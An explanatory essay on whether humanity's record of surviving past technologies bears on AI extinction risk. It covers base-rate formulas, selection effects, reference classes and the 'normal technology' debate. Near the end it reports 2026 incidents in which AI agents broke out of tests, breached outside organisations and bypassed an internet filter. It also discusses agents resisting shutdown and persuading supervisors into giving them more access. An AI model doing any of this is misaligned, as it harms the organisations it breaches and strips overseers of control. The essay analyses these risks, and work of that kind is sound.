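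Hardly anyone would accept 17% as the risk that electricity posed, and rightly so. Engineers understand what electric current does and know of no way for it to kill people everywhere at once. That knowledge justifies far more confidence than surviving two inventions does, but it is specific to electricity, so it gives no reason to be equally confident about AI.

### The starting assumption

Freitas-Groff expects his estimate to be too high because it starts at 50% and leaves out everything else people know, such as that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating it as something like an upper bound.

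Tom Davidson made a more general version of this criticism in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. Laplace's rule is an older formula related to Freitas-Groff's. It begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so after *n* cases without the event it gives a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). Sevilla and Erdil write in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that forecasters often use the rule to estimate base rates, and they propose a correction for a problem with applying it naively. The rule gives 25% for electricity and computing, and 9% for Freitas-Groff's nine categories. Laplace's rule and Freitas-Groff's formula are both standard ways to start without prior information, but their estimates can differ by almost a factor of two.

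Davidson mainly objects that both of these starting assumptions give an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening at the first opportunity. He notes that in 2003 Laplace's rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper that opened in the early 2000s, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. It would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, soon after a second country acquired the bomb. People had good reasons at the time to consider both figures far too high.

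His remedy is to add a number, *M*, to the denominator, making the estimate 1 ÷ (n + M + 2). He would choose *M* so that the starting probability looks reasonable given similar events. To start at 1%, for example, *M* has to be 98. The estimate is then about 0.9% after nine harmless inventions and about 0.55% after 81. If the starting probability is one in a million, even 81 harmless inventions leave the estimate almost unchanged.

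This makes it difficult to use the safety record as the main evidence for a very low risk. Anyone who estimates the risk at one in a million after a hundred inventions must have started close to that figure, and needs to justify that starting point separately. Someone who starts at 50% can lower their estimate a lot because of the record, but will still end up at about 0.5%.

The starting assumption matters less for events that have happened. Freitas-Groff also estimated how often an invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did, and got between 1% and 18% over 50 years, depending on which inventions he counted. Adding half an imaginary transformation makes little difference when the list contains several real ones, and he considers these figures fairly informative. In the extinction estimate, the imaginary half is the entire numerator.

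His estimate depended heavily on the reference class. Estimates for recognised extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases, averaged 0.005% over 50 years, roughly 700 times lower than his figure for inventions. He gave these threats more weight than inventions, and gave the most weight to what happens to other species when a more capable one appears. Consumer products gave 2.3%, but a failure in that class could be a car recall.

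Even the method of averaging had a large effect. The ordinary average across all his classes was about 4%, while the geometric average, which gives tiny estimates much more influence, was 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 5% and 0.0005% is about 2.5%, but their geometric average is 0.05%. He reports both and concludes that the sensible range for the probability of extinction by 2070 is one in 10,000 to one in six.

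### Drawing balls from an urn

*A toy model for technological existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same kind of reasoning to all new technology over the next century. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Most balls are white, meaning roughly harmless. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity has not drawn one yet.

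After *n* white balls, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next ball is white too. If it is, the chance for the one after that is (n + 2) ÷ (n + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

That is close to the share of all past and future draws that people will make in the coming period. The answer then depends on what counts as a draw.

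| One draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | About 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

Counting months since 1750 instead of years gives almost the same 28%, because the past and future draws both grow twelvefold. The estimate depends on how much invention lies ahead compared with how much has already happened. If people do ten times as much inventing in the next century as they have since 1750, a clean record since 1750 covers only a small part of all that inventing.

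Freitas-Groff rightly doesn't take the percentages literally. One reader objected that Laplace's rule makes a black ball certain to turn up eventually, since it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains none. This is a good objection, and accounting for it can lower the estimate a lot. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that threatening inventions can't cause extinction, and otherwise makes Freitas-Groff's assumptions. Surviving nine categories was certain if such inventions can't cause extinction, and had about a 19% chance if they can. Having survived all nine therefore lowers the probability that they can from 50% to about 16%. The 5% estimate applies only if they can, so the overall risk falls from 5% to about 0.8%.

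### Survivors can't record an extinction

All of these calculations treat human extinction as something people could have observed, but nobody would have survived to observe it. Anyone who looks back at the history of technology will find that no technology has killed everyone, however dangerous technology is. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

If a thousand planets each develop 81 threatening inventions, and each invention carries a 5% risk of extinction, only about 16 planets will survive. Historians on all 16 will find that no invention caused extinction, and those who use Freitas-Groff's formula will estimate the risk at 0.6% per invention, an eighth of the true figure. A family that has lived in central Washington since the 1970s has the same problem on a smaller scale in judging how likely a full Soviet attack was, because such an attack would have killed them.

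Writers disagree about whether this makes the record worthless. If we add a thousand more planets where each invention carries a risk of only 0.1%, about 922 of them will survive. A historian who knows only that she lives on a surviving planet should think hers is probably one of the safer ones, by odds of 922 to 16. On this view, our survival is evidence of safety. The paper that presents the urn model makes a similar reply, citing Toby Ord, who used the long survival of humans to estimate the risk from natural disasters.

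The reply requires us to reason as if we were a random pick from all the people on all the surviving planets, which not everyone accepts. If there is only one planet, and only survivors can ask the question, our existence was guaranteed whichever kind of planet this is. Philosophers haven't settled which way to reason, so anyone making an estimate from the record should at least mention that it depends on the answer.

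A lower threshold avoids most of the difficulty, because most people survive a disaster that kills one person in a hundred. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. He writes that none of the many technologies that appeared over the same history has caused a catastrophe of this size.

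Steinhardt's threshold is clear, but he doesn't say how many technologies he considered, so readers can't convert his count of zero into a rate. His result also depends on how he classifies events. He considered technological disasters such as industrial accidents, all of which had far smaller death tolls. He counted deaths in the world wars as war deaths, although the armies used nearly every technology of their time. No technology meets the threshold if only direct harm counts, but several do if harm that a technology enabled also counts.

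Selection also has much less effect on close calls, such as the false alarms at NORAD, because people survive them and can record them. The reader who objected to the urn model recommended studying nuclear close calls.

### Is there a reference class at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecast from past cases is less reliable the less the process behind the new case resembles the process behind the past ones. Future car crashes closely resemble past ones, but they argue that human extinction through AI is less like any past event than even a Greek exit from the euro would have been.

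Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a list of past inventions, or of extinct animals, contains no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative insights, and they use it heavily in their essay on normal technology, but they don't think it can support a number that a government could use to justify restricting people's freedom.

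This objection rules out reassuring numbers too, as with the tournament's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a principle about how governments should treat their citizens and doesn't make the risk any lower. They go further and write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that someone who can't estimate the risk can hardly know which policies would raise it.

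Another comment under the essay points out that the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity depends on whether people would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cancel the attempt because the overall risk was low. The same problem affects any count of inventions, because the record of past technologies includes everything people did to prevent disasters. Nuclear weapons have caused no extinction so far, but governments spent decades on treaties, hotlines and checks on their warning systems. A low rate estimated from that history describes the risk with such efforts in place, so it is not a reason to give them up.

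Professional forecasters have defended putting numbers on unprecedented events, arguing first that everybody forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and people interpret words like that very differently. When an American intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to various common phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers at least make it clear when one person means one in a million and another means one in a hundred.

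Defenders also argue that changes in a forecast are useful even when its level is uncertain. In December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks some newspapers and magazines called an invasion unlikely. A full-scale war in Europe had few close precedents, so this is reasonable evidence that people can forecast unusual events well.

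A good forecasting record on questions such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine is weaker evidence of accuracy about extinction, because forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and Russia had already taken Crimea in 2014. Defenders of using track records reply that AI also produces a stream of evidence, and that people who repeatedly misjudge its progress should lose credibility on extinction. The results of the 2022 tournament give that suggestion little support so far, since forecasters who did better on the settled questions were about as worried as the rest.

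A more technical objection is that evidence may not bring people's estimates of unprecedented catastrophes together. Two astronomers who begin with very different views on an asteroid will soon agree, because each new measurement of its path favours one view over the other. Their estimate is canonical, meaning that any reasonable scientist with the same evidence would end up near the same figure. According to this argument, competing theories about an unprecedented catastrophe mostly predict the same events until the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If one person gives a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, another gives 1%, and both expect an ordinary year, then an ordinary year gives neither a reason to change their estimate.

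Humanity's survival of past inventions doesn't help settle whether AI is an ordinary technology or a dangerous one that might pursue goals of its own. People who fear AI for that reason never expected electricity to be dangerous in the same way, so both views predicted with equal confidence that humanity would survive electricity. Adding another hundred such inventions to the count doesn't help. The count is evidence against a different claim, that powerful new technologies in general tend to cause extinction.

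Critics of this argument think it underrates the evidence. They point out that people on a planet never hit by a large meteor could still work out what one would do by applying physics they had learned from other things. Similarly, people can study how AI systems learn, how companies behave and how governments respond, and check each theory's claims about them. Supporters reply that everyone on the imaginary planet accepts the physics, whereas people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would or wouldn't cause a catastrophe. They can even draw opposite conclusions from the same event, such as when a new AI model finds thousands of software flaws and some people take this as a sign that AI will make attacks more dangerous, while others think it will improve defence.

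Both sides of that exchange could accept a practical remedy, which is to choose an event they expect to come before any catastrophe and agree in advance on which way it would move their estimates. The 2023 forecasting project searched for such events, but even the best one would barely have narrowed the gap between its sceptical and concerned groups.

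## Whether AI belongs among these technologies

Counting past inventions can't show whether AI resembles them. Many critics think it differs in the most important respect, since advanced AI might pursue goals, unlike electricity and computers. This objection applies to every version of the appeal to the safety record, because the technologies in all the samples did only what physics or their users made them do.

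A system can pursue a goal without feelings or desires if it chooses actions by whether they bring some result closer and tries something else when an attempt fails. Electric current can leak through worn insulation and kill someone, but it doesn't try another route once an electrician has replaced the wire. The faulty chip at NORAD turned zeros into twos whether or not the officers believed the display. Engineers could spend months on such faults because the faults wouldn't change to avoid detection.

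A system with a goal might react to being repaired. If operators blocked one route to the goal, it could find another. If a shutdown would keep it from its goal, avoiding the shutdown would be useful. Instrumental convergence is researchers' term for the idea that very different goals make some of the same steps useful, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.

The record does include opponents who adapt. People who write computer worms study the defences and change their methods, and defenders have mostly kept up. But those opponents had human limits, and hardly any of them would have gained from everyone's death, so their history shows how well people cope with other people who use technology.

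### Good technology and safe technology

Some people are reassured about AI because technology in general has been good for humanity, without comparing AI with any particular technology. Elmore (2023), in *The "technology" bucket error*, calls this a mistake about categories. Elmore, who argues for a pause in AI development, borrows the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon, who used it to mean treating separate questions as one. Salamon's example is a girl who won't admit she misspelled a word because she thinks a writer has to be able to spell.

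Elmore points out that the word "technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and the monitors that help people with diabetes, which have little in common except that they tend to increase what people can do. She adds that enthusiasts often leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, as if weapons were not technology. AI, she writes, could just as accurately be called a "weapon" or, once it becomes generally intelligent, an "alien mind". She asks how insisting on "technology" instead helps anyone make forecasts.

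The mistake involves two inferences, one from technologies in general to AI and one from "good" to "safe". The second fails even if the first is sound. In a comment on Elmore's post, Julian Hazell imagined a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe and a 90% chance that it makes the world wonderful. AI would then fit the rule that technology is usually good, but a person could still reasonably find the risk far too high.

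Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, defended the rule by comparing it with "lying is bad", which most people accept without believing that every lie is wrong. People can use a rule of thumb as a default until they have strong evidence, and Barnett had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to disaster. This is a fair defence of the rule, but he did not use it to conclude that AI is safe. In the same exchange, he called the existential risk from AI "way too high" and supported careful regulation. Rules of thumb also work best where mistakes do little harm, because people discover the exceptions by making mistakes.

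### The comparison with a dominant species

People sometimes tell Elmore that the world has never ended before. She replies that it has ended for most species that ever lived. Freitas-Groff tried to quantify that comparison by asking what share of species die out because a more capable one appears.

His inputs include the large animals that disappeared soon after people arrived, projections of how many mammal species people will eventually wipe out, and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. He also includes versions adjusted for humans being exceptional. The table shows his results beside those for threatening inventions, both for the first 50 years.

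| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more capable one appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions that cause human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

With the ordinary average, the comparison with species gives a risk estimate less than twice as high as the comparison with inventions. With the geometric average, it gives one about a fifth as high. Alexander's quick version of this contrast gave 100% for species and 0% for inventions. The two results are closer here partly because the formula for inventions starts at 50%, and partly because the species class includes some tiny estimates.

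Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to take the species comparison seriously. People often use it in arguments about superhuman AI, and most of those arguments concern intelligence or sudden jumps in ability, so they should also hold for intelligent animals. For example, if any capable agent tends to gather resources, human history should show it, and it does. He also gives two reasons for doubt. Animals may die out from biological causes that have no counterpart in AI, and an intelligent species may be fundamentally different from a machine.

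Sceptics can also point out that companies train AI systems, test them and can discard the ones that behave badly, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. This is less reassuring if the tests don't work on systems more capable than the testers.

A larger share of large animals survived in Africa than in the Americas or Australia, and a common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt. If that is right, the comparison between AI and a new species is also a reason to want AI to arrive slowly.

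Across all of Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would come to control averages 16% to 26%, depending on the method, compared with at most about 4% for extinction. Chimpanzees have survived the rise of humans, but people decide which forests remain. A similar future for humanity would not count as a failure under an extinction threshold.

### AI as a tool under human control

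Narayanan and Kapoor reject the species comparison. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has a well-defined way to rank species by intelligence, let alone on a single scale. They think the property that matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools.

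They therefore argue that people should compare AI with humans who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which an AI system is more intelligent than people working with its help, so they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate two steps by which more capable AI could become dangerous, first gaining power and then escaping human control. Many researchers who fear superintelligence assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they concentrate on giving them the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI from gaining that power. A chess program plays far better than any person but controls only its next move. In a nuclear reactor, automatic equipment handles whatever has to happen faster than a person can react, while people run the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of most jobs, much as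 factory workers came to supervise the machines that replaced their physical labor.

They have a serious answer to the agency objection. They argue that AI becomes a powerful agent only if people build it that way and give it access to money, equipment and decisions, and that companies have commercial reasons not to. They mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents that chase a single score like this to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

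Whether AI belongs with electricity and computing depends on what people choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a recommendation. Recommending that people keep AI under control is not evidence that they will. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that companies in a race have an incentive to release systems that make errors, even if their staff care about safety. She also cites ChaosGPT, a program from 2023 whose anonymous developer instructed it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but its developer was trying to create the kind of agent that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a reason to build.

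The AI Futures Project answers the claim about incoherence with a joke paper from 2017, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They argue that size is hard to define, since nobody can say whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, and that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human, however hard size is to define. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

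The joke shows that a vague concept can still be useful at the extremes, but not that AI will ever be as far ahead of people who use AI as Mozart was ahead of the shrew. The comparison with people who use AI also has a weakness. As oliviahelens notes, it is nearly true by construction that AI won't surpass them, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. A team with access to the best AI can always copy its answers and never lose to it.

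Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, promoted teams of a human and a computer after the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and for years such teams were stronger than computers alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human in such a team can now do little better than defer to the computer, but they attribute this to the computer's speed and think few important tasks are like chess.

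She offers two counterexamples in which speed is not the main obstacle. One is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90% accuracy, where earlier attempts had stalled at around 40%. But those attempts were also computer programs written by scientists, so AlphaFold was an improvement on earlier tools, and it pursues no goals. The other is mathematics, where AI systems have found new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years. This example is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, although mathematicians can check a finished proof, and few decisions in business or politics can be checked that way.

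### What would count as specific evidence

At the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor state the assumption behind their use of history, which is that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns, such as those of diffusion, to apply "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". They present this as a starting point that evidence can overturn, like Barnett's rule of thumb. The pattern they name concerns how technologies spread, not whether humanity survives them.

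Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI among the normal ones. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they write that they only propose treating AI as people treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, which they call "a very weak claim". The denial is fair, but a weaker claim can establish less about extinction, so their case for safety has to come from their arguments about control.

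The assumption that AI belongs among these technologies is useful as a starting point only if evidence could overturn it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's mind because of a single product, which makes some of the evidence irrelevant by their own account. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either, since their argument never relied on AI progress stalling. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and their critics write that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI". If so, both sides expect an uneventful year with today's systems, and such a year would not help decide between them.

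Narayanan and Kapoor did make two predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In this comparison, the humans could work in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

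The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should be at the human level. It suggested that people would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. It compared setting the limit by the best human performance to inferring the speed of light from the fastest human's running speed of 25 miles an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never thought human performance was fixed, and that better polls and tools, including AI tools, improve it. They argued that more calculation gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

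Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, has held so far. Citing the Forecasting Research Institute, oliviahelens reports that AI models have passed the median member of the public but remain about 20% behind superforecasters. That gap is roughly a year of progress at recent rates, and a straight-line projection has the models catching up in mid-2027. Catching up would not refute the prediction. Whether progress slows as the models approach the best humans will be more informative. It should slow if most of the remaining error is irreducible. If the models pass the best teams without slowing, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about where the limit is.

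The evidence against the persuasion prediction is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are trained humans by any reasonable standard.

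The remaining condition is that people must act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a similar case a year earlier, a study that tested whether AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity willingly, so the test doesn't show that AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. They wrote this before the 2026 result, so they did not invent the objection to explain that result. The prediction therefore still stands on their terms, but only because of the self-interest condition.

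Other evidence meets only some of the terms. In a 2025 experiment that oliviahelens cites, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than its human opponents in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the listener, but a person who changes an opinion in a debate gives up nothing. She also mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve the gravest possible harm to the person, but nobody can compare them with what a trained human would have done, and the chatbot's contribution is hard to establish.

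A proper test would compare how often AI and skilled human con artists get people to do something that plainly harms them, but few ethics boards would approve it. Researchers could come closer to such a test with simulated fraud, in which a volunteer who hands over a password loses nothing. The result would matter for extinction risk because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI will be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI system that could talk its supervisors into giving it more access would weaken many of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

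### Agents that reached outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 gave better evidence about goals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic admitted the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

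Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, describes two opposite readings of the Hugging Face attack. In one, hundreds of agents discovered each other, developed institutions and passed on a primitive culture. In the other, it was an ordinary security failure, with a weak barrier around the test, exposed passwords and agents that had more access than they needed. Both readings are based on the same record of the agents' reasoning, actions and more than 70,000 messages and files.

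Most commentators who prefer the ordinary reading focus on what OpenAI did. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He objects to describing agents as "giddy with excitement" and would prefer something closer to an air-crash report. Recorded Future, a security company, blames governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) echoes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated, fast-moving systems. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, agrees in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack was predictable, but this doesn't reassure her. She thinks it exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

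These readings conflict less than they seem to. Weak security explains how the agents got in, but not why they tried. METR, which investigated for OpenAI's report, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. That aim is mundane, but the agents took unauthorised steps to achieve it. Wires and boilers don't do this, and a computer worm does it only because its author wrote it to spread. The incident therefore supports the agency objection but not the talk of a civilisation.

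The attack also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations in some ways. It came to light within days, and they maintain that known methods would have prevented it. If they are right, it is evidence more about OpenAI's precautions than about the limits of control. An escape from barriers that independent experts had judged sound beforehand would be much stronger evidence against their view.

A later incident came somewhat closer to that. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run. Outsiders can't yet judge how good the filter was, so the incident might still be another case of poor precautions.

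### How to choose a comparison

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because one side cites electricity, the other cites the extinction of the mammoths, and nothing settles which comparison is right. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not decisive. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that lining them up shows what a high or low estimate of the risk depends on. In his own comparison, the more weight someone gives to humans' effect on animals, the more worried about AI that person should be. He doesn't claim that this shows how much weight to give it.

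The debate continues because AI belongs to several classes at once. It is a general-purpose technology and a kind of software, armies can use it as a weapon, and it may become an agent more capable than people. The right class for comparison depends on which shared feature produces the outcome in question. A whale, for example, is both a mammal and a sea creature, so other mammals are the useful comparison for whether it breathes air, and fish are the useful comparison for why it is streamlined.

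For the question of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, the relevant features are budgets, training and liability, and electricity and computers are good guides. For the question of extinction, one has to ask what kept earlier technologies from killing everyone, and whether it would still work with AI. There are several plausible answers:

- **Reach.** An electric shock harms only the person it passes through. For AI, the answer depends on which equipment and weapons a system could obtain or design, and people disagree about that.
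- **Passivity.** Earlier technologies did not work around people's defences. Some AI agents already do, in a limited way.
- **Repair.** People could switch machines off and fix them. Companies can still do this with AI, and nobody has shown whether it would hold for a system that was much more capable and had a reason to resist.
- **Motive.** Almost everyone who controlled a dangerous technology wanted humanity to survive. If an AI system pursued goals of its own, its motives would depend on how well its makers had trained it.

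Much of the evidence on whether AI belongs among these technologies will arrive before any catastrophe could. Developers can test whether agents try to avoid being shut down, and outside experts can approve controls in advance and then measure how often agents get past them. The comparison with ordinary technology will look better if agents get past controls less often as they grow more capable and the controls improve. If they do so more often despite better controls, the comparison with a rival species will deserve more weight, even if hospitals are still slow to buy AI.
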